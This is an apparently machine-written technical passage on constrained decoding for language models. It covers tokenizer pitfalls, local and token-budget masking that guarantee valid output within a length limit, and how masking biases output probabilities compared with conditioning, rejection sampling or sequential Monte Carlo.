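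Some tools use templates and tokenize the fixed text separately. In an example with Mistral 7B, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 25 to 27 for output with the templates and 4.2 for output without a constraint. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. Token healing is a partial remedy that removes the last token of fixed text before the model starts generating and lets the model write that text again as part of a longer token. The rest of the template keeps its original tokenization.

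The serving system in *SGLang* (2023) runs the original tokenizer over all the earlier text and the forced text together. This avoids splits such as "summary" into "summa" and "ry", and adds little work.

An engine can also commit to a split too early. With the merge list above, when the text so far is `[7`, the canonical token after `[` is `7]` if a bracket follows but `77` if another 7 follows. Real tokenizers cut text into blocks such as words, numbers and runs of punctuation, then encode each block separately. Asadulaev uses this to show that later text can usually change only the last block. His engine commits to the earlier blocks at once and holds back the last one unless a test shows that it is safe to commit.

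The proof assumes that adding more text doesn't move the cuts between earlier blocks. A test of one tokenizer on more than a million random cases found no exception. An exception could produce an unusual split, but the text would still be valid.

In these tests, the model wrote the name "Jean-Luc Moreau" without a constraint, but "Just-Luc Moreau" when the forced text was split into tokens differently from how the tokenizer splits it. Using the tokenizer's own split raised agreement with the unconstrained answers from 93% to 95%, a difference of roughly one value across the six outputs. The split can therefore affect an answer, but six outputs are little evidence of how often it does.

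Zhang and Arora (2026) found in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* that a model may itself produce an unusual split when a mask is in place. Their format required four spaces at the start of a line. The canonical split begins with a three-space token, because the tokenizer joins the fourth space to the quotation mark that follows. A small Qwen model gave the three-space token a score of 16.63 and a single space 16.88. Greedy decoding therefore took the single space, and the whole output used about 40% more tokens than with the canonical split.

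They then compared normal masked decoding with a faster method that always writes forced text in its canonical split. Every output matched the format. Across several models, the two methods chose the same value in 85% to 96% of fields with a fixed list of options, but in only 47% to 69% of number fields and 50% to 74% of free-text fields.

It isn't clear that the canonical split led to better values. For the small Qwen model, the canonical method produced the more probable text in 31 of 64 cases, and the typical difference in probability was zero. Zhang and Arora did not measure whether the values were correct. Together with Asadulaev's example, their results show that forced splits can change answers, but not that one policy is more accurate in general.

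### Allowing only canonical tokenizations

A stricter solution builds the tokenizer's behaviour into the rule. Cognetta and Okazaki show that a finite transducer can represent byte-pair encoding exactly. This is surprising because the tokenizer doesn't work from left to right and can apply a merge late in a word before one at its beginning. Composing this transducer with a format gives an automaton that accepts only canonical tokenizations of valid texts. An improved construction made this step more than 200 times faster.

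With the merge list above, the resulting automaton for the bracket format permits only `[` at the start. After `[`, it permits `77` or `7]`, and after any `77`, it permits `77`, `7]` or `]`. It never uses the tokens `7` or `[7`. Each bracketed number made of 7s now has a single tokenization, and all of these numbers can still be produced.

The canonical rule isn't minimally invasive, however, because it overrides the model even when the model gives a higher probability to an unusual split that would lead to valid text. In Zhang and Arora's example, it would force the token of three spaces. Cognetta and Okazaki expect the rule to help because it matches the model's training, but they present this as a theoretical advantage.

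### Where the translation can fail

The composition theorem depends on an accurate list of the tokens and their texts, which is easy to get wrong in practice. *Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation* describes an engine built for Llama 2. The engine's developers ran into many subtle problems, some of which also exist in established libraries.

The vocabulary may lack characters that the format needs. The theorem determines which token sequences are valid, but it doesn't guarantee that every valid text has one. With the eight tokens above, the model can't write `[407]`, because 7 is the only digit in the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues give the example of a format for hexadecimal numbers and a vocabulary that contains only the digits 0 to 9. The output is still valid, but the model can't produce some correct answers.

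The model can also get stuck if the vocabulary lacks a token for a single character. Suppose the format requires exactly one digit in square brackets, and the vocabulary has no separate `]`. The model can write `[` and then `7]`, but if it starts with `[7`, it has no token to close the bracket. An engine that checks only whether the characters so far are legal would permit `[7`. To prevent this, it has to remove the token automaton's dead states. The problem can't occur if every single character or byte is also a token, which Cognetta and Okazaki assume, as do Park and colleagues.

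A token can also contain only part of a character. The standard text encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter but two to four bytes for most other characters. The letter é takes two bytes, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal, and many tokenizers have a separate token for each byte. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) proves that a model with such tokens can always produce byte sequences that are not valid text. A rule written over characters can't check C3 on its own, because that byte isn't a complete character.

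The solution is to write the automaton over bytes, so that é becomes two steps, C3 and then A9. The rule must then also enforce valid UTF-8. If it allows any byte except a quotation mark in a text value, the model can write C3 followed by an ordinary letter, which is invalid. Depending on the software, the receiving program may report an error, drop the byte or insert a replacement symbol. A correct rule permits only the bytes 80 to BF after C3.

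Special tokens, such as the end-of-text token and padding, need separate treatment. Padding fills unused positions and has no text of its own. If an engine treated padding as an empty string, it would allow padding in every state, because adding nothing never breaks a format. The model could then write padding until it reached the token limit. The engine should allow the end-of-text token only in accepting states. Xu and Bouyarmane exclude special tokens from their proof that their engine produces the same output as a standard automaton.

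The theorem also assumes that the final text is the tokens' texts joined end to end. Some tokenizers remove a space at the beginning, so the engine has to model that step.

Finally, the engine and the model may use different versions of the tokenizer. A model represents tokens by number. Suppose the eight tokens above are numbered 0 to 7, in the order listed. If a new version removes `[7`, number 4, every later token moves down by one, so number 5 changes from `7]` to `]]`.

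If the engine still uses the old list, its mask permits token 5 after `[` and `7`. The engine records a complete output, but the actual text is `[7]]`. The theorem is still true for the old vocabulary, which the model no longer uses. To prevent this error, the engine can build its automaton from the vocabulary file the model loaded. A validator would also catch it.

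## Masking so that every output finishes in a valid state

For each state, the token automaton lists the tokens that fit and the state each one leads to. Constrained decoding consults this list inside the sampling loop. In the version that Koo and colleagues give, the software adds three steps to the basic loop:

1. Once the model has scored every token, look up which tokens the automaton allows in its current state.
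2. Replace the score of every other token with minus infinity before turning the scores into probabilities.
3. After the draw, move the automaton to the state that the new token leads to.

The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a forbidden token has probability exactly 0 at any temperature. The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The mask allows the end-of-text token only in accepting states.

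### What local masking guarantees

Local masking allows a token if it leads to a live state, which is a state from which some completion, however long, makes the text valid. We can prove by induction, much as for the MFM encoder, that such a completion always exists.

- The start state is live, unless the format has no valid outputs at all. The engine can check this before it runs the model.
- If the current state is live, so is the next one, because every allowed token leads to a live state.
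- The mask is never empty. In an accepting state it contains the end-of-text token. In any other live state a completion exists, and the first token of that completion leads to a live state.
- The model can end the text only in an accepting state, so every output that ends with the end-of-text token is valid.

The proof assumes only that every chosen token is an allowed one. It therefore holds for any prompt and any model weights, whether the tokens are chosen by random sampling, greedy decoding or an adversary.

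*ChopChop* (2025) calls a constrained decoding method sound if every text it returns is valid, and complete if it returns every valid text with nonzero probability. Local masking is sound for outputs that end with the end-of-text token. It is complete if the vocabulary can spell every valid text, the token limit leaves enough room, and the sampling rule gives every allowed token a nonzero probability. Greedy decoding is not complete, because it can return only one text per prompt.

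### Live states and principal states

A principal state needs an edge for every data block, while a live state needs only one path to a valid final state. One path is enough for sampling because nobody has to recover the model's preferred token from the text.

The two kinds of state also require different searches. A code designer can keep deleting states with too few edges until every remaining state has enough. With a threshold of one edge, this procedure would keep some states from which a format's output could never finish. Suppose the eight-token vocabulary for the bracket format had no token containing a closing bracket. State q2, which the text reaches after its first digit, would still have the tokens `7` and `77`, which both lead back to q2. The procedure would therefore keep q2, although the number could never end. A disk encoder could safely follow such a loop, because a (d,k)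 sequence can stop almost anywhere.

For a format, the engine has to search backwards from the accepting states. It starts with the set of those states, adds every state with a token that leads into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. It then deletes all other states and the tokens that lead to them. In the example without closing brackets, only q3 would remain. Since the start state would be deleted, the engine could report that no valid output exists.

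This search has to use tokens, because a missing token can create a dead end that a search over characters would miss. In the earlier example with exactly one digit and no separate `]` token, the model could start with the token `[7` and then get stuck. The backward search reaches q3, then q1 (through `7]`) and q0 (through `[`), but never q2. The engine therefore deletes q2 and forbids `[7`, which leaves `[` followed by `7]` as the only way to write the output.

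Some services let callers ban particular tokens. A banned token has the same effect as a missing one, so the engine should remove it before it searches for live states.

Methods for generating code rely on the same property, although a finite automaton or a stack cannot express all the rules of a programming language. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) uses a tree of parsers designed so that every state the model can reach can be extended to a valid program. The property does not limit the length of that extension.

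### Why valid steps may never reach the end

Suppose a model always gives `77` the highest probability after it opens the bracket. Under greedy decoding with local masking, it writes `[`, `77`, `77`, `77` and so on. Each token is legal because a closing bracket could still follow, but the model never writes one. The token limit cuts the text off in q2, so the output is invalid.

Random sampling helps only if the model gives enough probability to the tokens that end the number. If their combined probability is 1% at every step, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the number is still unfinished after 100 steps. A higher token limit reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

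Some models might not finish even without a limit. Suppose the probability of closing the bracket is 1/4 at the first step after the opening digit, 1/9 at the next, then 1/16, and so on. The chance that the number never ends is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)··· = 1/2.

The model has a chance to finish at every step, yet half of its outputs would go on forever. It is therefore impossible to prove that generation with local masking always finishes for every model.

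Most constraint engines have this weakness. Dang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, Outlines, XGrammar and the structured-output modes of commercial services all use local masking, so none of them guarantees a valid output within a token limit. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) report the same about the open-source engines in a comparison of methods in *Stay Within Your Bounds*.

Collura and colleagues also tested whether a higher token limit solves the problem, using 100 JSON tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B and Outlines, 91% of outputs matched the schema at limits of both 512 and 4,096 tokens. With SynCode, the rate stayed at 83%, while the average time per output rose from 13 to 114 seconds. Some generations evidently continued until they reached the limit.

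They blame the failures on local masking, which gives the model no signal to start closing what it has opened. This can explain only some of the failures, because all of SynCode's outputs in this test parsed as JSON. The 17% that failed had broken the schema in some other way, so the engine must have enforced a looser rule than the schema.

### Counting the tokens needed to finish

The solution is to keep track of how many tokens the text still needs. Let need(q) be the smallest number of tokens that leads from state q to an accepting state. It is 0 if q is accepting. Otherwise,

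need(q) = min over tokens t that fit in q of [1 + need(next(q, t))],

where next(q, t) is the state that token t leads to. This is a shortest-path problem in which every token has length 1. The engine starts with 0 for the accepting states and infinity for the rest, then applies the formula repeatedly until nothing changes.

| Round | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
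| 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After `[`, the single token `7]` completes the output, so q1 needs one token. From the start, the model needs two, for example `[7` and `]`. States that are not live keep the value infinity, so this calculation also finds the dead ends.

With r tokens left, the budget mask allows a token only if the token itself, any forced text the engine inserts after it, and the shortest continuation from there to an accepting state take at most r tokens in total. The mask also allows the end-of-text token in accepting states. That token doesn't have to fit within the limit, because an output that reaches an accepting state with its last token is already complete.

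This example uses the bracket format with a limit of four tokens and a greedy model that ranks `77` first whenever it fits and ranks `7]` above `]`.

| Tokens left | State | Budget mask allows | Token written | With local masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | q0 | `[`, `[7` | `[` | `[` |
| 3 | q1 | `7`, `77`, `7]` | `77` | `77` |
| 2 | q2 | `7`, `77`, `]`, `7]` | `77` | `77` |
| 1 | q2 | `]`, `7]` | `7]` | `77` |

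The budget mask produces `[77777]`, and local masking produces `[777777` without a closing bracket. The masks differ only at the last token, where adding `77` and then closing the bracket would take two tokens and only one is left.

Local masking can produce 43 token sequences within this limit. The bracketed number is complete in 27 of them, and the limit cuts it off in the other 16. The budget mask removes exactly those 16.

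### Why no looser mask has the guarantee

Asadulaev proves that the budget mask guarantees a valid output for every model and every sampling rule if need(start) does not exceed the limit. He also proves that it is the least restrictive mask with this guarantee.

The proof of validity shows that need(q) never exceeds r, the number of tokens left. This is true at the start by assumption. Suppose it is true at some step. If q isn't accepting, the first token of a shortest completion leads to a state that needs need(q) − 1 tokens. That is at most r − 1, so the mask allows at least that token. Every token the mask allows leads to a state that needs at most r − 1 tokens, and r − 1 are left after the model writes it. When none are left, the current state needs zero tokens, so it is accepting.

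A looser mask cannot guarantee that every model's output finishes in a valid state. It would allow a token after which even the shortest completion exceeds the length limit. Some model gives that token the highest probability at that point, and the limit will cut its output off.

If need(start) exceeds the limit, no valid output fits, so the engine can return an error before running the model. For example, no bracketed number fits in one token with this vocabulary.

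When the token limit is generous, the budget mask has no effect on most of the output. On Asadulaev's six test schemas, reaching a valid end never needed more than 17 to 38 tokens, depending on the schema, so the mask could affect only the last few dozen tokens before the limit. An output that ends earlier is identical to the one from local masking.

### Masking before other filters

Many systems also remove improbable tokens before sampling one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If such a filter runs before the mask, it may remove every token the mask allows.

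Suppose the text is in q2 with one token left, and the model's probabilities are as follows.

| Token | Model's probability | Filter first, then mask | Mask first, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `77` | 0.60 | removed by the mask | removed by the mask |
| `7` | 0.30 | removed by the mask | removed by the mask |
| `7]` | 0.06 | removed by the filter | 0.67 |
| `]` | 0.03 | removed by the filter | 0.33 |
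| all others | 0.01 | removed by the filter | removed by the mask |

If the software applies top-k with k = 2 or top-p with p = 0.9 before the budget mask, the filter keeps only `77` and `7`, and the mask forbids both. The software would then have to divide by zero to rescale the probabilities. If it applies the mask first, the filter receives only allowed tokens and always keeps at least one. The proof still applies, since it covers any way of choosing among the allowed tokens. The filter can still make some valid texts impossible to generate, so the method may no longer be complete.

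Collura and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their decoder adds tokens from the grammar to the model's top k tokens, so it always has a way to finish, however low a probability the model assigns it.

### The forward and backward passes

Dang and colleagues compute the budget mask with matrix operations that run efficiently on a GPU. They pad finished outputs so that every output has exactly n tokens. For each state and each number of remaining tokens, a backward pass stores a 1 if the state can reach an accepting state in exactly that many steps, and a 0 otherwise.

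| Tokens left | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With padding, an entry is 1 exactly when need(q) is at most the number of tokens left. The table doesn't depend on what the model writes, so the engine can prepare it in advance. During generation, a forward pass finds the states that each candidate token would lead to. The mask allows a token if at least one of those states has a 1 in the row for the number of tokens that would remain.

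A token can lead to several states because this method also accepts nondeterministic automata, which can be much smaller than deterministic ones. Suppose a function has the optional integer fields x1 to xn and y1 to yn, in that order, and at least one matching pair must be present. When a deterministic automaton reaches the y fields, its state has to record which x fields the text contained, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets. A nondeterministic automaton can follow a separate branch for each pair and accept if any branch succeeds, so its size grows only linearly with n. For the SQL grammar in the paper's tests, the token-level nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, but building the deterministic version ran the computer out of memory.

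Both masks were tested on 1,000 function-calling tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and a limit of 128 tokens. Each run generated 4 or 16 candidate outputs in parallel, which is meant to reduce the bias from rescaling probabilities at each step.

| Format | Candidates | Valid with local masking | Valid with the budget mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4 | 95.26% | 100% |
| JSON | 16 | 95.40% | 100% |
| Python-like | 4 | 98.12% | 100% |
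| Python-like | 16 | 99.20% | 100% |

Generating more candidates hardly improved JSON validity under local masking. In a separate timing test, the budget mask took 1.10 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, and local masking took 1.08 times as long. The difference between the two masks is about the size of the measurement error, so guaranteeing a valid finish added almost no time per token compared with local masking.

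### Tests at every possible limit

Asadulaev tested the shortest-path version on six JSON schemas with Qwen3.5 2B. For each schema, he tried every even token limit from 2 up to the length of the model's full answer.

| Schema | Full answer (tokens) | Shortest valid output (tokens) | Workable limits tested | Valid with budget mask | Valid without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
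| Tool call | 29 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Product | 57 | 37 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Event | 75 | 18 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Classification | 58 | 22 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Contact card | 74 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | | | 90 | 90 | 3 |

At the other 72 limits, which were too low for any valid output, both methods failed, as the theorem predicts.

The large gap between 90 and 3 follows from the choice of limits. Nearly every limit was shorter than the model's full answer, so without the budget mask nearly every output was cut off. The three exceptions came from the three schemas whose full answer has an even number of tokens, where the highest limit was just long enough. The test therefore checks that the software follows the theorem at every workable limit tried, but it doesn't measure how often truncation happens in ordinary use.

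All these runs used greedy decoding on one laptop with a single model family. The budget rule also held in Asadulaev's automated test suite, which simulates deliberately unfavourable token choices and so is a more useful check of a guarantee that should hold for any model.

### Limits for nested formats

For nested formats, an engine can calculate the distance to a valid end by adding up the number of tokens needed to close each open level, since it can't store a separate distance for every possible stack.

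For each state and each place to return to on the stack, Asadulaev's engine stores the length in bytes of the shortest text that completes that level. These lengths add up to the length of the shortest completion of the whole output. If every single byte is also a token, the model can write this completion one byte at a time, so a completion of m bytes never needs more than m tokens. The engine allows a token only if the number of bytes needed to finish after it is no greater than the number of tokens left.

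This rule is safe but stricter than necessary, because it treats each closing bracket as a separate token. Suppose brackets can nest, the text so far is `[`, and two tokens are left. The model could write the token `[7` and then the token `]]`, completing `[[7]]` exactly at the limit. The rule forbids `[7` because it would leave two brackets to close with only one token left.

In a test of 61 combinations of schema and token limit, using four recursive schemas, 54 outputs were valid with this rule and 2 without it. The seven failures with the rule were all at the lowest limits. Above a threshold of between 12 and 20 tokens, depending on the schema, every limit tested gave a valid output.

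*TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) also estimates the fewest tokens needed to complete a JSON text. It uses properties of LL(1) parsers, which choose each grammar rule by looking only at the next symbol. The method kept JSON valid under strict token limits, and Kato and Tarashima could combine it with more advanced search methods to improve the content.

Collura and colleagues' decoder accepts any context-free grammar. Before generation, it computes a distance for every stack up to a chosen height, and it can compute others as needed. Each distance is an upper bound on the number of tokens needed to finish, based on an actual way to finish. The decoder discards every token that would make the distance exceed the remaining limit.

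The worked example uses a format of balanced parentheses followed by an x, with one token per character and a limit of three tokens. If the model starts with an opening parenthesis, two tokens are left. A second opening parenthesis would leave only one, but the output would still need two closing parentheses and the x, so the decoder removes that option. The only possible output from there is `()x`.

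The paper proves that every output the decoder returns is valid, and that the decoder always returns one if the distance from the start is within the limit. At each step, the grammar supplies the first token of a known completion, so at least one text can always still finish. If the starting distance is too large, the decoder reports that it can't certify a completion. A shorter completion may still exist, because the distance is only an upper bound.

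With a limit of 120 tokens, every output from each of three models on the 100 JSON tasks matched its schema. With Llama 3.1 8B, the other constraint engines produced matching outputs on between 79% and 90% of tasks. The decoder took 4.0 seconds per output, compared with 1.7 seconds for the model alone. Preparation took about 0.3 seconds for a JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for an SQL grammar with up to three nested queries.

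The SQL tests also show that validity is a poor indicator of quality. The decoder normally uses beam search, which develops several texts in parallel and keeps the most promising ones. With four texts and no other guidance, 60.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's queries returned the right result. With only one text, every query was still valid SQL, but the share fell to 22.1%, well below the model's 53.8% without any constraint. When the model's proposals break the grammar, a decoder with only one text has to continue with a token supplied by the grammar, which may make little sense in context.

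### Keeping one verified ending in reserve

For some formats, even an approximate table of distances is impractical. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) studies models that translate sentences into formal graphs of their meaning. The notation allows references to concepts that appear later in the output. For example, "Patient +2" points two concepts ahead, so the output can't end until at least two more concepts have followed. The graph must also be connected and free of cycles. A context-free grammar can't check all of this, and how much more output is needed to finish depends on the whole structure built so far.

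Zhang's method, accepting-path decoding, doesn't calculate the shortest ending. It always keeps one complete ending that fits within the limit, and checks that ending by running it through the automaton. At each step it does the following:

1. It looks at the tokens that the model ranks above the next token of the stored ending, from the most probable down.
2. For each of these tokens, it tries to build a new ending that fits within the remaining limit, and checks it with the automaton.
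3. It writes the first token for which this works and stores the new ending.
4. If none of them works, it writes the next token of the stored ending.

After every step there is still a verified ending that fits, so by induction the output is always valid. If the program that builds the endings misses one that exists, the method may forbid a token the model would otherwise have chosen, but the output stays valid. This makes the method more restrictive than Asadulaev's mask, which never forbids a token that could still lead to a valid output in time.

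Zhang tested the method on 1,132 sentences with a fine-tuned model of 0.8 billion parameters. About 90% of the correct graphs fit within the first limit, 68 tokens, and about 95% fit within the second, 78 tokens. The quality score measures how closely each output matches the correct graph, from 0 to 100, and invalid outputs score 0.

| Method | Valid at 68 tokens | Valid at 78 tokens | Score at 68 tokens | Score at 78 tokens |
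|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 93.5% | 96.8% | 86.27 | 89.28 |
| New ending required at every step | 99.9% | 99.8% | 91.26 | 91.61 |
| Accepting-path decoding | 100% | 100% | 91.33 | 91.72 |
| Local masking, then repair | 100% | 100% | 91.27 | 91.69 |

The method in the second row has no stored ending and stops if it can't build a new one. It failed on only one sentence at the lower limit and two at the higher. To test how much the stored ending matters, Zhang withheld some of the new endings. With half of them missing, the method without a stored ending completed 572 sentences, and accepting-path decoding completed all 1,132.

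The repair method in the last row generates a longer text with local masking, then goes back to the latest point from which a verified ending fits and adds that ending. It scored almost as well as accepting-path decoding, but it had to delete up to 27 tokens from an output, which is a problem if the system has already sent them to the user. Repair may be good enough for a program that waits for the complete output.

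### Valid outputs with missing content

A budget mask makes the output fit the limit, but the model generates text as if it had unlimited space until the mask forces it to finish. Asadulaev shows this with a conference description that takes 75 tokens in full.

| Token limit | Output |
|---|---|
| 320 | Complete, with the title, date, location and three named attendees |
| 48 | Only one attendee, whose name is "Dr." |
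| 32 | The date is "2026-11-", the venue, city and country are empty, and the attendee list is empty |
| 24 | The date is empty too |
| 40, no budget mask | Cut off at the start of the first attendee's name, so the JSON is invalid |

All the outputs with the budget mask match the schema, but a program that reads the 32-token version cannot tell that the conference had attendees. The invalid output in the last row contains more correct information, but any parser would reject it. The budget mask can therefore turn an error that is easy to detect into one that isn't. The same thing happened in the bracket example, where local masking left an open bracket and the budget mask returned a smaller number than the model was writing.

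The simplest way to reduce this risk is to set a limit well above the length of a normal answer, so that the budget mask affects only outputs that run on far too long. A stricter schema also helps. If the date must have eight digits and the attendee list must have at least one entry, the engine can't save tokens by leaving them out. The shortest valid output becomes longer, and a limit that is too low causes an error before generation starts. A schema with a minimum length for names would still accept "Dr.", though, because the automaton can't check whether a name is complete.

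The engine can also report when the limit has changed an output. With greedy decoding, it can check at each step whether the budget mask removed the token that local masking would have chosen. If so, the caller can treat the output as truncated, even though it is valid, and try again with a higher limit.

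## How masking changes the probabilities of valid outputs

A budget mask makes every output valid, but so would a program that always returned the same valid text. People who sample from a model usually also want valid outputs to keep the relative probabilities the model gives them. Local masking and budget masks both distort these relative probabilities, sometimes badly. A validator can't detect the distortion because each output is still valid.

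### Two samplers that are always valid

Suppose a model uses a customer's message to fill in the city field of a form, and the format permits only New Delhi and Los Angeles. For the first token, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Los" 0.4. After "New", it gives "Delhi" only 0.01, because the message points to New York. After "Los", it gives "Angeles" 0.9.

| Output | Model without a mask | Local masking | Conditional distribution |
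|---|---|---|---|
| New York (invalid) | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| New Delhi | 0.6% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Los Angeles | 36% | 40% | 98.4% |
| Los Gatos (invalid) | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Both first tokens are legal, so with local masking the model picks "New" 60% of the time. "York" is then masked, which leaves "Delhi" as the only option, so the model outputs New Delhi 60% of the time. The conditional distribution instead rescales the model's probabilities once, over whole valid outputs. The two valid outputs have a total probability of 0.006 + 0.36 = 0.366, so New Delhi gets 0.006/0.366, or about 1.6%.

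At every step, local masking divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. The second step divides by 0.01 for New Delhi, which makes that output 100 times more probable, but by 0.9 for Los Angeles, which makes it only about 1.1 times more probable. Local masking therefore gives the largest increase to the outputs that the model was least likely to finish.

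Greedy decoding has the same problem. With local masking, it always picks "New" first and returns New Delhi, although the model assigns Los Angeles 60 times the probability of New Delhi.

Neither sampler gives the right answer for a customer in New York. The conditional distribution preserves the model's relative probabilities for the permitted values, but the developer would still have to add New York to the list.

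### The correction factor

To sample correctly one token at a time, the software needs to know how likely the model is to finish validly after each possible token. Let h(s) be the probability that the model, continuing without a mask from the text s, ends with a valid output. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probability of the next token t:

P(t | s, valid output) = p(t | s) · h(st) / h(s),

where p(t | s) is the model's own probability and st is the text with t added. In the example, "New" gets 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.366, again about 1.6%.

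The factor h is 1 for a finished valid output and 0 for a text that can no longer become valid. For every other text, it is the average over the next token:

h(s) = Σₜ p(t | s) h(st).

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the formula for the next token and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that local masking gives the right probabilities at a step only if h is the same for every allowed token.

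If the model gives every token a positive probability, h is positive exactly when the text can still become valid. Local masking checks only whether h is zero and treats all positive values alike, which biases the probabilities of valid outputs. The budget mask checks only whether a valid ending can fit within the token limit, so it prevents unfinished outputs but doesn't correct this bias.

### When the factor is easy to compute

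For a run-length rule, the correction factor follows from counting. Suppose a source gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, and its output must obey the (1,3) rule. Let Nᵢ(m) be the number of legal continuations of m symbols from state i. Each has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so h is Nᵢ(m)/2ᵐ. Putting this into the formula, the powers of 2 cancel, and the correct probability of moving from state i to state j is

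Nⱼ(m − 1) / Nᵢ(m).

In state s1 with 11 symbols left, a 0 leads to s2, which has 47 legal continuations of ten symbols, and a 1 leads to s0, which has 41. The correct probabilities are therefore 47/88 (53.4%) for 0 and 41/88 (46.6%) for 1, whereas local masking would give each 50%.

For long sequences, Nᵢ(m) grows in proportion to λᵐwᵢ, where λ is about 1.4656 and wᵢ is the state's weight in the eigenvector that determines the rule's capacity. The probability of moving from i to j therefore approaches

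wⱼ / (λwᵢ).

Weights of 1.148 for s2, 1 for s0 and 1.466 for s1 again give 53.4% and 46.6%, the transition probabilities of the maximum-entropy source. Local masking produces the fair-coin source, which is less efficient.

The calculation needs only one number for each combination of state and remaining symbol count. Dang and colleagues perform it for any deterministic automaton with the same backward pass that produces the budget mask, except that the pass counts valid endings instead of recording only whether one exists.

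A language model's probabilities depend on the whole text, so no such table works. After "New", the automaton for the city field is in the same state whatever the customer wrote, but h may be 0.01 for a customer in New York and 0.95 for one in India. An exact calculation has to run the model on every possible continuation. Nie and colleagues prove that for general context-free grammars the problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is #P-hard even if each token's probability does not depend on the context.

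Small finite formats are an exception because the software can run the model on every valid output, record the probabilities and rescale them. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings and removed the bias almost entirely. This would also work for our list of two cities.

### How large the distortion can be

Total variation distance, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs. In the city example it is 0.584, because local masking returns New Delhi 58.4 percentage points too often.

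The distance between the masked and conditional distributions is small if the model usually writes valid output without a mask. Let v be the probability that it does so on a given prompt. Local masking and conditioning both divide the model's probabilities by numbers no greater than 1, so neither makes any valid output less probable. The two distributions therefore overlap by at least v, and the distance between them is at most 1 − v. If a model gets the format right 99% of the time on a prompt, masking changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most one percentage point relative to conditioning. Describing the format clearly in the prompt therefore reduces the bias as well as the need for a mask.

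With Qwen3-8B, Nie and colleagues measured distances of 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. By the bound above, a distance of 0.68 means that the model writes a valid string at most 32% of the time without a mask. For balanced bracket strings of length 16 and maximum depth 3, the distance was 0.996. This is an extreme case, because without a mask the model would have produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. A later calculation with a prompt for generating brackets gave a larger distance still.

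Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, doesn't remove the bias either. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. This procedure reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, but when a mask is applied, that distribution is the locally masked one. Nie and colleagues proved this and confirmed it in 33 combinations of model and format.

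### Generating without a mask and rejecting invalid outputs

Rejection sampling, which means validating each output and retrying with the same prompt until one is valid, samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on validity. Each attempt produces any given valid output with the probability the model assigns to it, so the accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities. Researchers often use rejection sampling as the reference for testing other methods.

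In the city example, rejection sampling accepts 36.6% of attempts, so it needs 2.7 on average. With a limit of ten attempts, about 1% of runs return nothing. For the bracket strings, it would need about ten million attempts.

A developer can combine the two methods by making up to ten attempts without a mask and, if they all fail, one with a budget mask. This always returns a valid output if the budget is large enough for one. In the example, the combination uses the mask only 1% of the time, so the total variation distance falls from 0.584 to about 0.006.

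### Learning from earlier samples

In 2024 Kanghee Park and colleagues described the bias of masking in a paper on grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates the correction factor, h, from its own samples. It initially sets h to 1 after every legal token, so the first sample starts with "New" 60% of the time. If it does, only 1% of the probability at the next step is on legal tokens, and ASAp lowers the factor for "New" to 0.01. The next sample then starts with "New" about 1.5% of the time. Once a sample has also started with "Los", both factors are exact.

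Longer outputs have far more branches, and ASAp has to visit them to improve its estimates. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ASAp on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, because running it until its estimates settled would have taken too long. At that point, its output distribution was further from the conditional distribution than that of ordinary masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per sample, and masking took 3.0.

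### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. In the simplest version, each particle adds a token sampled under the mask and receives a weight equal to the total probability, before masking, of the tokens the mask allowed. The algorithm then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so it copies some and drops others.

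With 100 particles in the city example, about 60 start with "New" and 40 with "Los". At the next step, each "New" particle has weight 0.01 and each "Los" particle has weight 0.9. The total weights are 0.6 and 36, which gives "New" the correct share of 1.6%. With only a few particles, all of them may start with "New", so there is no "Los" particle to copy.

| Particles | Probability that the returned output is New Delhi |
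|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36.5% |
| 4 | 14.5% |
| 16 | 2.0% |
| Limit | 1.6% |

Each particle needs its own run of the model at every step, although a graphics processor can process several at once. Harder formats need more particles because the loss of probability may appear many tokens after the choice that caused it.

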